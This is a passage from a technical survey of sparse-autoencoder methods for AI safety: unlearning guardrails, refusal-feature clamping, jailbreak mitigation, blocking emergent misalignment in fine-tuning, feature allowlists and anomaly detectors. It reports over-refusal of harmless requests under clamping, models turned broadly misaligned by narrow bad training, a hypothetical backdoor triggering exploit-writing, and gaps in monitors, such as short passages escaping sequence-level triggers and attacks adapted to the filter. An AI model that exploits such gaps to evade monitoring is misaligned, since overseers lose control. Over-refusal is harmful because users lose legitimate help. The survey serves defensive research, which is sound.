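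*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* introduces Dynamic SAE Guardrails, which makes one decision for the whole text instead of deciding token by token. The rule has three steps:

1. Count the tokens on which at least one blocked feature fires, and divide by the length of the text. Call this share ρ.
2. Calculate ρ for many ordinary texts and set the threshold at a high percentile, usually the 95th.
3. If a new text exceeds the threshold, clamp every blocked feature to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

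Suppose the threshold is set at a ρ of 0.2 because 95% of ordinary texts fall below it. If blocked features fire on 6 tokens of a 50-token question, ρ is 0.12 and the model answers as usual. If they fire on 20 tokens, ρ is 0.4 and the clamp applies throughout. An occasional stray activation no longer has any effect, but about 5% of the ordinary texts used to set the threshold would still trigger the clamp.

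The study tested the method on gemma-2-2b-it, using only WMDP and MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in every ordering of the options, so the unmodified model scores 100% on both sets. For each method, the table gives the setting with the lowest WMDP score among those that kept at least 99% of the MMLU score.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |
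| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| SCRUB | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| NPO | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| SSD | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The last four rows show other unlearning methods that change the weights. They removed almost nothing within the 99% limit. Dynamic SAE Guardrails came close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, was no worse than the original model's.

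The study also measured the effects of the trigger and of better feature selection separately. With the study's selection method and the older token-by-token clamp, WMDP accuracy was on average 8% lower than with Farrell and colleagues' selection, at similar MMLU scores, but strong clamps still damaged general knowledge. Adding the trigger kept MMLU accuracy above 99%, so most of the reduction in side effects came from not clamping features on ordinary texts.

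The margin over RMU is less certain. In *Don't Forget It!*, RMU reduced the base version of the same model almost to chance accuracy with no loss on MMLU. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and question sets differ, but they suggest that RMU's score depends heavily on careful tuning.

The MMLU questions, on history, geography, computer science and human ageing, are also easy to tell apart from questions about viruses. A harder test in the same study used two sets of BBC news articles, one to forget and one to keep. Dynamic SAE Guardrails removed 98.5% of the model's measured knowledge of the articles to forget and 4.2% of its knowledge of the articles to keep. The trigger can evidently separate texts that are much closer in style and subject than virology and geography. The method was less successful at preventing word-for-word recitation of articles, which fell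 by 44%.

A sequence-level trigger can miss a short dangerous passage in a long harmless document, because ρ is a share of the whole text and may not reach the threshold. The token-by-token rule would still catch the passage.

The study also retrained the models on the forgotten material, using the WMDP questions themselves. The RMU model quickly recovered its accuracy and eventually outscored an ordinary model given the same training. Accuracy rose more slowly when Dynamic SAE Guardrails was applied only after the retraining. When the clamp was also on during retraining, accuracy stayed near guessing for about seven passes through the questions. Keeping the clamp on during retraining assumes that the company keeps control of it, for example by offering fine-tuning through its own service.

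### Forcing refusal on

An operator can find a feature that makes the model refuse and clamp it to a high value, instead of suppressing every dangerous topic. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They attached an SAE with 24,576 features to the residual stream after the sixth layer, looked at the features active while the model refused one plainly unsafe request, and tested which of them raised refusal rates. Feature 22373 did so most consistently. They then clamped it to 10 or 12 on every prompt, safe or unsafe.

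| Measure | No clamp | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Safety instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Success of multi-turn jailbreaks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

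Clamping a refusal feature on made the model much harder to misuse but, unsurprisingly, also made it refuse many harmless requests. The model also lost general ability, which is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its responses to the knowledge and mathematics questions, so it was answering but getting more questions wrong. It also became much more likely to choose option C on MMLU, whatever the question.

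The researchers also amplified a feature for Western philosophy in the same model to test whether refusal was a special case. Accuracy fell again, in some tests by more than with the refusal feature. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests that holding any one feature at a high value on every token causes the damage, and that safety has no special conflict with ability. Clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B similarly raised refusals of unsafe requests from 60% to 80% but lowered the GSM8K score from 79% to 61%.

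A plain safety instruction in Phi-3 Mini's prompt did about as well as the stronger clamp against multi-turn jailbreaks, with almost no loss of ability. It was much weaker on the single-turn WildGuard requests.

### Spreading the change over many features

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* reports much lower costs. Its method, CC-Delta, which picks features from paired prompts, doesn't fix them at a set value. It takes each feature's average difference between the two prompts, Δᵢ, multiplies it by a constant α that sets how strong the intervention is, and adds the result to the feature's current strength:

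fᵢ′ = fᵢ + αΔᵢ

The software adds the reconstruction error back before the next layer. Effective settings usually involved tens to hundreds of features.

The closest comparison is contrastive activation addition, a form of dense steering. It computes the average difference between the activations on the two kinds of prompt and adds this directly to the residual stream, without an SAE. The study tested both methods on four chat models against twelve types of jailbreak. The safety score comes from automatic graders that rate how harmful the answers are. Utility is the average of three scores, for MMLU, instruction following and fluency. The table shows each method's safest setting among those that lowered none of those three scores by more than 10 points. It also shows results for a simple reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly.

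| Model (safety / utility) | No defence | CC-Delta | Dense steering | Reminder in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 60.4 / 70.5 | 60.1 / 74.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 63.8 / 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 57.3 / 80.8 | 64.1 / 85.1 |

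CC-Delta clearly beats dense steering on Qwen and Llama, is slightly ahead on the smaller Gemma model, and nearly ties on the larger one. It mostly harms instruction following, which drops by 7 to 9 points, while MMLU drops by less than 3. But the reminder does better than CC-Delta on Llama, with no loss of utility, and achieves a good part of CC-Delta's gain on the other models. Retraining can also do better than CC-Delta. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed, gave Qwen a safety score of 79.5 and a utility score of 83.1, using about twice as much training data as CC-Delta.

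CC-Delta's advantage over dense steering was larger against an adaptive attack, in which another language model revised each request in response to the target's answers. Without a defence, Llama's safety score fell to 17.3. With the 10-point limit on losses, CC-Delta raised it to 32.0 and dense steering to 18.3. With a 25-point limit, CC-Delta reached 66.7 and dense steering stayed at 18.3.

### Why the two refusal studies paid different prices

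Part of the difference comes from how the studies report their results. CC-Delta's figures come from settings chosen to keep every loss within 10 points. O'Brien and colleagues set no such limit, and even their milder clamp lowered scores by 10 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K. Without a limit, CC-Delta reaches safety scores of about 99, but fluency falls to 20 or less out of 100 on all four models.

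The choice of features also matters. The CC-Delta study tested this on Llama by removing parts of its selection procedure. The trade-off between safety and utility got worse when the study averaged over the whole prompt instead of only the words of the request, and when it ranked features by the size of the difference without testing whether the difference was consistent. Making both changes left the model safe but nearly useless.

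CC-Delta also edits features differently from O'Brien and colleagues, who forced one feature to the same high value on every token, including tokens where it would normally be inactive. CC-Delta spreads its change over many features and scales each change to a difference that occurs between real prompts. The study attributes earlier failures to using only a handful of features and trusting automatic labels too much. The first explanation fits O'Brien and colleagues, but the second doesn't, because they chose their feature by measuring refusals.

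No experiment has separated these explanations from more basic differences between the studies. O'Brien and colleagues used a small dictionary at an early layer of Phi-3 Mini, while CC-Delta used dictionaries of about 65,000 to 131,000 features in the middle layers of other models. Selective triggering, which greatly helped with unlearning, can't explain their different results, because both methods apply their changes to every prompt.

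In fact, once an engineer has fixed the features and the strength α, CC-Delta adds the same vector to the activation on every ordinary token:

x′ = x + α Σ Δᵢ dᵢ

where the sum covers the chosen features. The feature strengths fᵢ have dropped out, so the engineer can calculate the vector once and discard the SAE. This is also much faster, because running the SAE made the intervention 13 to 29 times slower. The features help to find a good direction, but the running system doesn't check whether any of them is active.

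The 25 features that CC-Delta ranks highest for Llama all fire less on a request when a jailbreak surrounds it, so the method turns them up instead of suppressing them as dangerous concepts. One has a label about free speech and assembly, which sounds relevant, but others have labels about musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. An operator who reviewed the list by its labels would probably have removed most of the features.

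### Restraining features during training

Developers can also try to stop training from strengthening unwanted features, instead of clamping them while the model runs. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) applied this to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. This raised the share of seriously misaligned answers from 0% to 40% on test questions about other subjects, such as deception and power-seeking.

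They chose the features in three stages:

1. They compared the original model with the misaligned one and took the 250 features whose activity had risen most and the 250 whose activity had fallen most.
2. They tested each candidate in both models. Pushing the original model along a useful feature's direction should make it misbehave, and pushing the misaligned model the other way should make it behave better. They kept the 40 best from each group.
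3. They tried a range of strengths for each remaining feature and measured its effect at the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The final list had 20 features.

They then started again from the original model and repeated the training on bad financial advice with an added penalty. Let fₖ be the strength of feature k in the model during training, and fₖ⁰ its strength in a frozen copy of the original that reads the same text. The loss is

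loss = training loss + λ [ Σ₊ ReLU(fₖ − fₖ⁰)² + Σ₋ ReLU(fₖ⁰ − fₖ)² ]

averaged over the tokens that the model is learning to produce. The first sum covers the features that had risen in the misaligned model, and the second covers those that had fallen. Suppose a feature in the first group has a strength of 2 in the original model. If training raises it to 5, the penalty is 9, and if training lowers it to 1, there is no penalty. The model may still use the feature as much as it did before. The second sum protects helpful features from fading.

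| λ | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |

At the highest setting, 12% of answers were incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu brought incoherence close to its normal level by freezing the layers after layer 20, where they had attached the SAE. With those layers frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%.

Blocking the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the researchers trained the model on other kinds of bad material, including legal advice and insecure code. With λ at 13,000, averaged over six subjects, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. The test was deliberately difficult because the training task was to give bad advice, and the model had to learn this without behaving badly elsewhere. A model learning a harmless skill wouldn't face the same conflict.

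The choice of features made a large difference. Penalising 20 random features had no effect on misalignment, and penalising the 20 whose activity had changed most gave only part of the benefit. Many features change during training without causing the bad behaviour. The method also did better than four alternatives, including steering the model after training and a general penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. It requires finding the features and running an extra pass through the frozen copy at every training step, but neither the SAE nor the copy is needed after training.

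Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, also intervenes during training. It removes chosen concepts from the model's activations, so the model has to learn the task without them. BLOCK-EM is less strict, since it lets a feature stay at its original strength and penalizes increases rather than preventing them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu group concept ablation with related work that constrains a model's internal representations, and contrast their own automatic search with approaches that specify the concepts in advance. Their four comparison methods don't include concept ablation, so the results don't show which method works better.

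### Misalignment returns with longer training

BLOCK-EM's main results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the training, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They examined three possible reasons.

The features might have changed meaning as the model changed, so that the penalty no longer applied to the right computation. The researchers think this is unlikely because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. This is fairly weak evidence because a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature still represents the same thing.

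Misalignment returned even when the layers after the penalty were frozen, so it doesn't depend on those layers learning the bad behaviour themselves. In another test, the researchers replaced the relapsed model's layer 20 activations with those of the original model for each new token as it wrote its answers. The misalignment disappeared, so whatever caused it was already present by layer 20.

This leaves the possibility that the list was incomplete, and that training had found other directions at the same layer with a similar effect. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the relapsed model, they found new features that could change its behaviour. Adding these to the list kept misalignment lower during longer training. In their other experiments, larger sets of features generally reduced misalignment further, but the largest also made the model worse at its training task, and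 a strong penalty on many features could destabilise training.

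## Can a model run on an allowlist of familiar features?

The blocklist in BLOCK-EM became less effective over longer training, apparently because training strengthened directions that weren't on the list. An allowlist is meant to prevent this by suppressing every feature that isn't on it, including any whose danger nobody has noticed. The operator still has to define ordinary work, which in practice means collecting reference data, or text that the operator accepts as in scope.

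### Building the list

For a train company's enquiry assistant, the reference data might be past conversations about timetables, fares and refunds. The operator then takes five steps:

1. Run the reference data through the model and record every feature's strength on every token, in the answers as well as the questions.
2. For each feature, calculate the share of tokens on which it fires: pᵢ = (tokens where fᵢ > 0) / (all tokens).
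3. Choose a threshold τ and allow every feature for which pᵢ is at least τ.
4. While the model runs, set every feature that isn't allowed to zero, rebuild the activation from the rest, and either keep or drop the reconstruction error.
5. Test the filtered model on in-scope text that was not part of step 1. If its answers have become worse, lower the threshold or collect more reference data.

Step 2 resembles the frequency comparison that Farrell and colleagues used for their blocklist, but it needs no dangerous text. It also needs no feature labels, so an operator could use a list of several thousand features without learning what most of them represent. This saves a lot of work but makes the list hard to audit.

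Suppose the train company's reference data contains one million tokens, and four of the features fire as follows.

| Feature | Tokens | Allowed if τ is 1 in 10,000 | Allowed if τ is 1 in 100,000 | Allowed if τ is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station names | 30,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund rules | 600 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help for wheelchair users | 40 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hazardous chemicals | 3 | No | No | Yes |

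The hazardous-chemicals feature fired because one passenger asked about taking a gas canister on board. At the lowest threshold, that single question is enough to put the feature on the allowlist. The highest threshold keeps it out but also removes a feature that the assistant needs. The middle threshold gives the right result here, but only because the needed feature happens to be more common than the unwanted one.

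### Why rare features go first

A threshold removes features based on how often they fire, which has little to do with how important they are. Features for grammar, punctuation and the form of a question fire in almost any text, so any reasonable threshold would keep them. They would also be useful for almost any dangerous task. The threshold removes specific features first, such as a medical assistant's feature for a rare drug interaction, which may fire on only a handful of tokens and still determine whether the advice is safe.

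Even an operator who allows every feature that fired at least once in a sample of legitimate conversations will block some legitimate features. If a feature occurs in a share q of legitimate conversations, a sample of n conversations misses it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−qn). For a feature that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, that probability is 37% with a sample of 10,000 conversations and 5% with 30,000.

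A dictionary can have many rare features, so their combined loss may matter even if losing any one of them matters little. The operator can estimate this loss from the number of features that appeared in exactly one conversation. If a feature appears in each conversation with probability q, it appears in exactly one of n conversations with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. The probability that it is absent from all n and then appears in the next one is q(1 − q)ⁿ, which is smaller by a factor of about n. So dividing the number of features seen in exactly one conversation by n gives an estimate of how many unseen features the next legitimate conversation will contain. If 2,000 features appeared in just one of 10,000 conversations, the estimate is 0.2, and up to a fifth of legitimate conversations would lose at least one feature even if the allowlist included every feature seen at least once.

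Larger dictionaries tend to make this worse because they divide concepts among narrower features that each fire less often. An allowlist built from Templeton and colleagues' sample of ten million tokens would exclude about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary, whether those features were useless or just rare.

The count also depends on features firing reliably when their concept appears. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) checked whether features still fired on shortened versions of their own published example texts. It excluded features that did so less than 90% of the time, and the excluded share was larger in wider dictionaries. A feature could therefore look familiar in long documents but fail to fire on short ones about the same subject. Reference data needs to match the deployment in length and format as well as in topic.

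Some concepts that are important in a specialised deployment may not have features, because a dictionary trained on general text has a limited number of features, and most of them represent frequent, generic patterns. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical text, using 195,000 clinical questions and answers and the layer 20 activations of Gemma-2 models. These SAEs explained up to 20% more of the variance than conventional ones.

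A dictionary like this might serve as an allowlist without a threshold. All its features come from in-scope text, so the operator could allow every one and drop the reconstruction error. However, medical text shares grammar and many concepts with other text, so a medical dictionary may still reconstruct much of what the operator wants to exclude. O'Neill and colleagues were trying to improve reconstruction and interpretability, so the dictionary's value as a filter would need a separate test.

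The loss of a rare feature is hard to notice, as with any mistaken clamp. An operator who can't accept that risk could use the record of familiar features to flag unusual text rather than suppress features, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) does.

### How few features a narrow task needs

Interpretability researchers had already run models on small sets of features to test their explanations of how the models work. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "the keys". They estimated how much each feature affected the choice, kept those with the largest effects, and fixed everything else at its average value. They then measured how much of the behaviour survived:

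faithfulness = (m(kept) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb, measured with only the chosen parts kept, with none kept, and with the full model. A score of 1 means the chosen parts account for all of the model's preference.

In Pythia-70M, a total of about 100 features and reconstruction errors was enough to preserve most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. Removing the errors in the residual stream made the model do much worse, and keeping more features did not make up for the loss.

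This result is encouraging for allowlists because the model did something useful with very few features. But choosing a verb is much easier than running an assistant, since it is only one small part of writing a sentence. Marks and colleagues also picked features by their effect on the verb choice, which a frequency threshold doesn't measure. And they fixed the other features at their averages, which disturbs the model differently from setting them to zero, the method used by the allowlist in step 4.

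### Hernandez's SAE filters

Hernandez's master's thesis is the most direct attempt to build an allowlist from SAE features. He uses SAE filters after training to restrict a model to its intended domain. He argues that researchers have paid too little attention to passive scoping at this stage, when a developer can still edit the model's weights or activations.

Hernandez compares the filters with two simpler ways of keeping a model on topic. Prompt engineering gives the model careful instructions, and LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. He concludes that the filters make a model safer than either alternative but "leave room for improvements".

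Prompting and standard fine-tuning are fairly weak baselines. Delcourt, Baek, Hernandez and colleagues tested several scoping methods on two small Llama 3.2 models (1 billion and 3 billion parameters), treating the STEM questions in MMLU as in scope and the other subjects as out of scope. Prompts were unreliable and often made the models worse without keeping them on topic. Standard fine-tuning did better, but it only modestly reduced accuracy on the out-of-scope subjects.

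The effect may be modest partly because the models did poorly even before scoping. They answered 33% and 48% of the STEM questions correctly and scored similarly on the other subjects. Guessing would get 25% right, so the smaller model's score had little room to fall.

The best method was a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. At the best layers, it separated STEM from other questions with over 90% accuracy. It greatly reduced out-of-scope answers and had little effect on in-scope ones. Delcourt and colleagues did not test an SAE filter. They thought training a dictionary would take too many resources for this purpose, although an operator might be able to use an existing one.

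The classifier learned from labelled examples of both in-scope and out-of-scope questions, an advantage that an allowlist lacks. It is hard to predict how the classifier would handle text unlike either kind, such as code or an attack in another language. An allowlist learns only from in-scope text, and its main attraction is that it should also restrict kinds of text that nobody collected. A fair comparison would use kinds of out-of-scope text that were not in the classifier's training data.

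### Allowing every feature and dropping the error

An allowlist that drops the reconstruction error removes both the features that aren't on the list and everything the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tested the effect of removing only the error. They allowed every feature and replaced the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ at one middle layer.

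They tested six open models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, using about 218 harmful requests for each. They sent the requests both plain and with text added by GCG or BEAST, two automated attacks for getting past a model's refusals. Each attack could adapt to the system it faced, including the SAE if there was one. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer, first without the SAE and then with it.

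| Model | Plain request | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8 → 8.3 | 53.2 → 23.9 | 13.8 → 6.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6 → 1.8 | 77.3 → 38.1 | 16.2 → 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8 → 33.5 | 74.8 → 41.5 | 31.2 → 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 → 26.1 | 49.5 → 14.2 | 12.4 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 → 10.1 | 43.1 → 5.5 | 22.5 → 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 → 16.1 | 53.2 → 16.1 | 26.0 → 8.8 |

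Saiyed and colleagues report that GCG had a median success rate of 55.0% without the SAE and 19.05% with it. For BEAST, the median fell by about half, from 19.35% to 9.7%. The GCG results for individual models give slightly different medians, 53.2% without the SAE and 20.0% with it, but the drop is still large and occurs in all six models.

The BEAST result is less informative. On four of the six unmodified models, BEAST produced fewer harmful answers than the same requests with nothing added, so it hardly worked as an attack. Llama 3.1 8B also answered plain harmful requests more often with the SAE than without it. Dropping the error may have removed some of the computation that normally leads that model to refuse.

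The researchers attribute this to the SAE acting as a bottleneck, which leaves an attack fewer ways to influence the model. The model may also have simply got worse, giving answers too confused for a grader to count as harmful. The study includes no benchmark of general ability that would rule this out. When the researchers tried 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automatic grader, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another.

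The amount the SAE leaves out does seem to matter. The researchers compared five SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, each with about 16,000 features but a different L0, which is the average number of features active per token. An SAE with a lower L0 usually leaves a larger error. The researchers attacked each version of the model with GCG text prepared against the unmodified model, where it succeeded 77.3% of the time.

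| L0 | Attack success with the SAE |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

The sweep shows a clear trend, but its attacks were prepared without the SAE. In the main experiment on the same model, with an SAE at layer 19, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when prepared without the SAE and 38.1% when prepared with it. An attacker who knows about the filter would therefore probably succeed much more often than the attacks in the sweep did.

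Saiyed and colleagues also tested the SAE at different layers of Gemma-2 9B. Attacks prepared against the unmodified model succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5, 3.7% at layer 10, 13.9% at layer 20, 8.1% at layer 30 and 51.4% at layer 35. The researchers recommend the middle layers, saying that early layers give the most protection but disturb the model's ordinary behaviour.

Their evidence for that disturbance is the rate of harmful answers to plain requests, which was 12.2% with the SAE at layer 5, compared with 1.8% at layer 19 and 29.6% with no SAE. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate reached 23.9% with the SAE at layer 27, compared with 18.8% for the unmodified model. These figures concern refusals and don't measure how much filtering at each layer worsened the model at mathematics, writing or anything else a customer might want.

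Dropping the SAE's reconstruction error can reduce harmful answers even without an allowlist, so an experiment on an allowlist needs a control that uses the same SAE with every feature allowed. A second control could allow a random set of features the same size as the allowlist. Without these controls, an operator could credit a carefully chosen list with an improvement that came from the SAE itself or from general damage to the model.

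Saiyed and colleagues compared the strongest features on different pieces of text, dividing the number of features two texts share by the number that appear in either. Attack texts scored 0.36 against one another, and random texts scored 0.33. Attack texts were therefore hardly more alike than random ones, although the researchers conclude that attacks rely on a common set of features. Attack texts scored only 0.09 against random texts, so the two groups use largely different features. If in-scope text also rarely uses the features found in attacks, an allowlist could suppress them, which a filter that permits everything cannot do.

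Fine-tuning may recover some of the performance lost when an operator drops the SAE's reconstruction error. Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark fine-tuned language models to work better with an SAE in place, which closed 30% to 55% of the gap in prediction loss that the SAE had caused. The same approach might help a model adjust to an allowlist, but it could also undermine the list by teaching the model to use permitted features for computation that the suppressed ones used to perform.

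### Dangers nobody named

The main argument for an allowlist, as for passive scoping in general, is that it protects against dangers nobody has identified. Suppose someone has hidden a backdoor in the train company's model, so that a secret phrase makes it write software exploits. A blocklist helps only if the safety team thought to include the relevant programming features. An allowlist built from conversations about timetables and refunds would probably leave those features out, even if the operator had never considered that such an attack was possible.

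Delcourt and colleagues also base their argument on default deny in computer security. They add that people will never agree on a complete list of unacceptable uses, but a company can usually say what its own assistant is for.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, also want language models to follow least privilege. They point out that providers usually serve one model through one interface, exposing the same capabilities for every request. They think the idea has made little progress because nobody has settled what "access" means inside a model, or how to restrict it without retraining or running several models. One answer is an SAE allowlist, which defines access to a capability as permission for certain features to act. Rauba and colleagues propose a mechanism that does not use SAEs.

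### The breadth of a general assistant

An allowlist works best when the model's job is narrow. The reference data for a general assistant would have to cover chemistry homework, computer code, medical worries and crime novels. Each new subject adds features to the list and almost never removes any. The evolution feature that Farrell and colleagues considered for a bioweapons blocklist would be allowed if the data included a pupil's question about natural selection. As the scope widens, the allowlist comes closer to permitting every feature, like the filter that Saiyed and colleagues tested. Any remaining protection would then come from discarding the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

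An operator could instead keep several narrow lists and choose one for each user or request. A school pupil might get a list that covers school biology, while a hospital laboratory might get one that includes detailed virology. This keeps each list short, but another system has to select the right one. If it selects based on the text of the request, an attacker can pretend to be a virologist. Verified accounts could be used instead, but the protection would depend on how reliable the verification is, and many users have no professional status to verify.

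Narrow lists have a limit too, because a model's behaviour can be new and harmful even when every active feature is familiar. The danger may lie in how the features combine. A medical assistant needs features for overdoses to warn people about them, but the same features would help it tell someone a lethal dose. The train company's assistant could cheat customers out of refunds using only the features for dates, money and polite apology.

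The operator can remove some of these cases by cleaning the reference data, but removing a harmful conversation does little if harmless ones contain the same features. An allowlist therefore protects most when the harm the operator wants to prevent requires subject matter unrelated to the job, such as virology for a timetable assistant. It protects very little against fraud by the same assistant, because fraud uses the same features as the assistant's ordinary work.

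## Can unfamiliar feature activity be detected?

An operator who flags unfamiliar features instead of suppressing them needs a score for how unfamiliar an activation is and a threshold for raising an alert.

### Four signals and their scores

The simplest signal is a feature that never fired on the reference data. The score is a count:

N = number of features with fᵢ > 0 now and fᵢ = 0 on every reference token

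If no passenger in the train company's reference data mentioned hazardous chemicals, a question about them would probably raise N by at least 1.

A familiar feature can also fire at an unusual strength. Let μᵢ and σᵢ be the mean and standard deviation of the feature's strength on the reference data. The score is

zᵢ = (fᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

If a feature for complaints has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a strength of 4 gives a score zᵢ of 4. A strength can also be unusually low. The operator can get one score for the whole activation by squaring each zᵢ and adding up the squares.

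The features may all have ordinary strengths but form an unusual combination. The usual score for this is the Mahalanobis distance, D:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of current strengths, μ the list of their means, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the strengths vary together. Suppose features for station names and ticket prices usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above their means, D is about 2. If one is two standard deviations above its mean and the other is two below, D is about 9, although neither strength is more unusual on its own than before.

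Combinations of features are hard to score because there are so many. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and no realistic reference data would contain every harmless pair. The covariance matrix requires a value for each pair, so researchers often assume that features vary independently, which discards the information about combinations. Other researchers group the reference data into clusters and measure the distance to the nearest cluster.

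The last signal is an unusually large reconstruction error. Its score divides the squared length of the error by a typical value, such as the median on the reference data:

R = ‖e‖² / s

A score of 3 means the squared error is three times the median. R does not show what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine some of these signals in an "energy score":

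F = ‖e‖² / s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the SAE's training examples on which feature i fires. A feature with a strength of 2 adds 13.8 to the score if it fires on one example in 1,000, 4.4 if it fires on one in ten, and nothing if it fires on half. An operator could calculate pᵢ from reference data instead, but would need to give features that never fired a small positive value, because the formula is infinite at zero.

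### How false alarms add up

Suppose 0.1% of legitimate tokens activate a feature that never fired on the reference data. If tokens are independent, the chance that a prompt of n tokens raises at least one alert is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For a 1,000-token prompt, this is about 63%. A rule that looks reliable on single tokens would therefore flag most long prompts.

The operator could ignore weak firing, but the monitor would then miss any danger that activates features only weakly. Even if this cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% of tokens, about 10% of legitimate 1,000-token prompts would still raise an alert. Pooling, which combines the scores of many tokens before deciding whether to raise an alert, can reduce false alarms further. The table shows how often different pooling rules would flag legitimate prompts at the original rate of 0.1% of tokens.

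| Alert if new features fire on | 1,000-token prompt | 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 token | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| At least 2 tokens | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| At least 5 tokens | 0.4% | 97% |
| At least 0.5% of tokens | 0.4% | Almost never |

A fixed limit on the number of flagged tokens stops working as prompts get longer, because false alarms add up. A limit on the share of flagged tokens works at any length but, as with Dynamic SAE Guardrails, can miss a short dangerous passage in a long document. The operator could instead check each stretch of 100 tokens separately. If false alarms occur independently across tokens, the chance of five or more in any given stretch is less than one in ten million.

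Real tokens aren't independent, though. A passenger with a rare illness will probably mention it several times, and its name may take up several tokens. Because unusual tokens cluster like this, fewer than 63% of prompts would contain one, but those that do are more likely to exceed a limit on the number or share of such tokens. The operator has to measure the false-alarm rate on legitimate conversations that weren't used to build the list.

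### Alice and Bob

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, have tested whether scores like these can show when a model is answering unusually. They call the problem mechanistic anomaly detection, a term from Paul Christiano. The detector learns only from examples of normal behaviour and has to recognise abnormal behaviour from the model's internal activity.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced the test. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it named Bob. They then fitted a detector to easy prompts naming Alice and tested whether it could tell hard prompts naming Bob from hard prompts naming Alice.

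The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. EleutherAI reports an average of 0.95 for the original experiment, but the detector could have succeeded just by detecting which name was in the prompt.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 names for each character. The trusted reference data contained four of the Alice-like names and only questions from the easiest quarter. The test data contained twelve other names for each character and only questions from the hardest quarter. A detector therefore had to detect the change in behaviour without flagging new names or harder questions.

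Two SAE scores were tested on Llama 3.1 8B. One counted features that had never fired on the trusted data. The other measured how unusual the features' activation strengths were, treating features as independent. For comparison, the Mahalanobis distance was calculated on the model's activations without an SAE. The table gives AUROC for each task, with scores combined across layers.

| Task | SAE: new features | SAE: unusual strengths | Raw activations |
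|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
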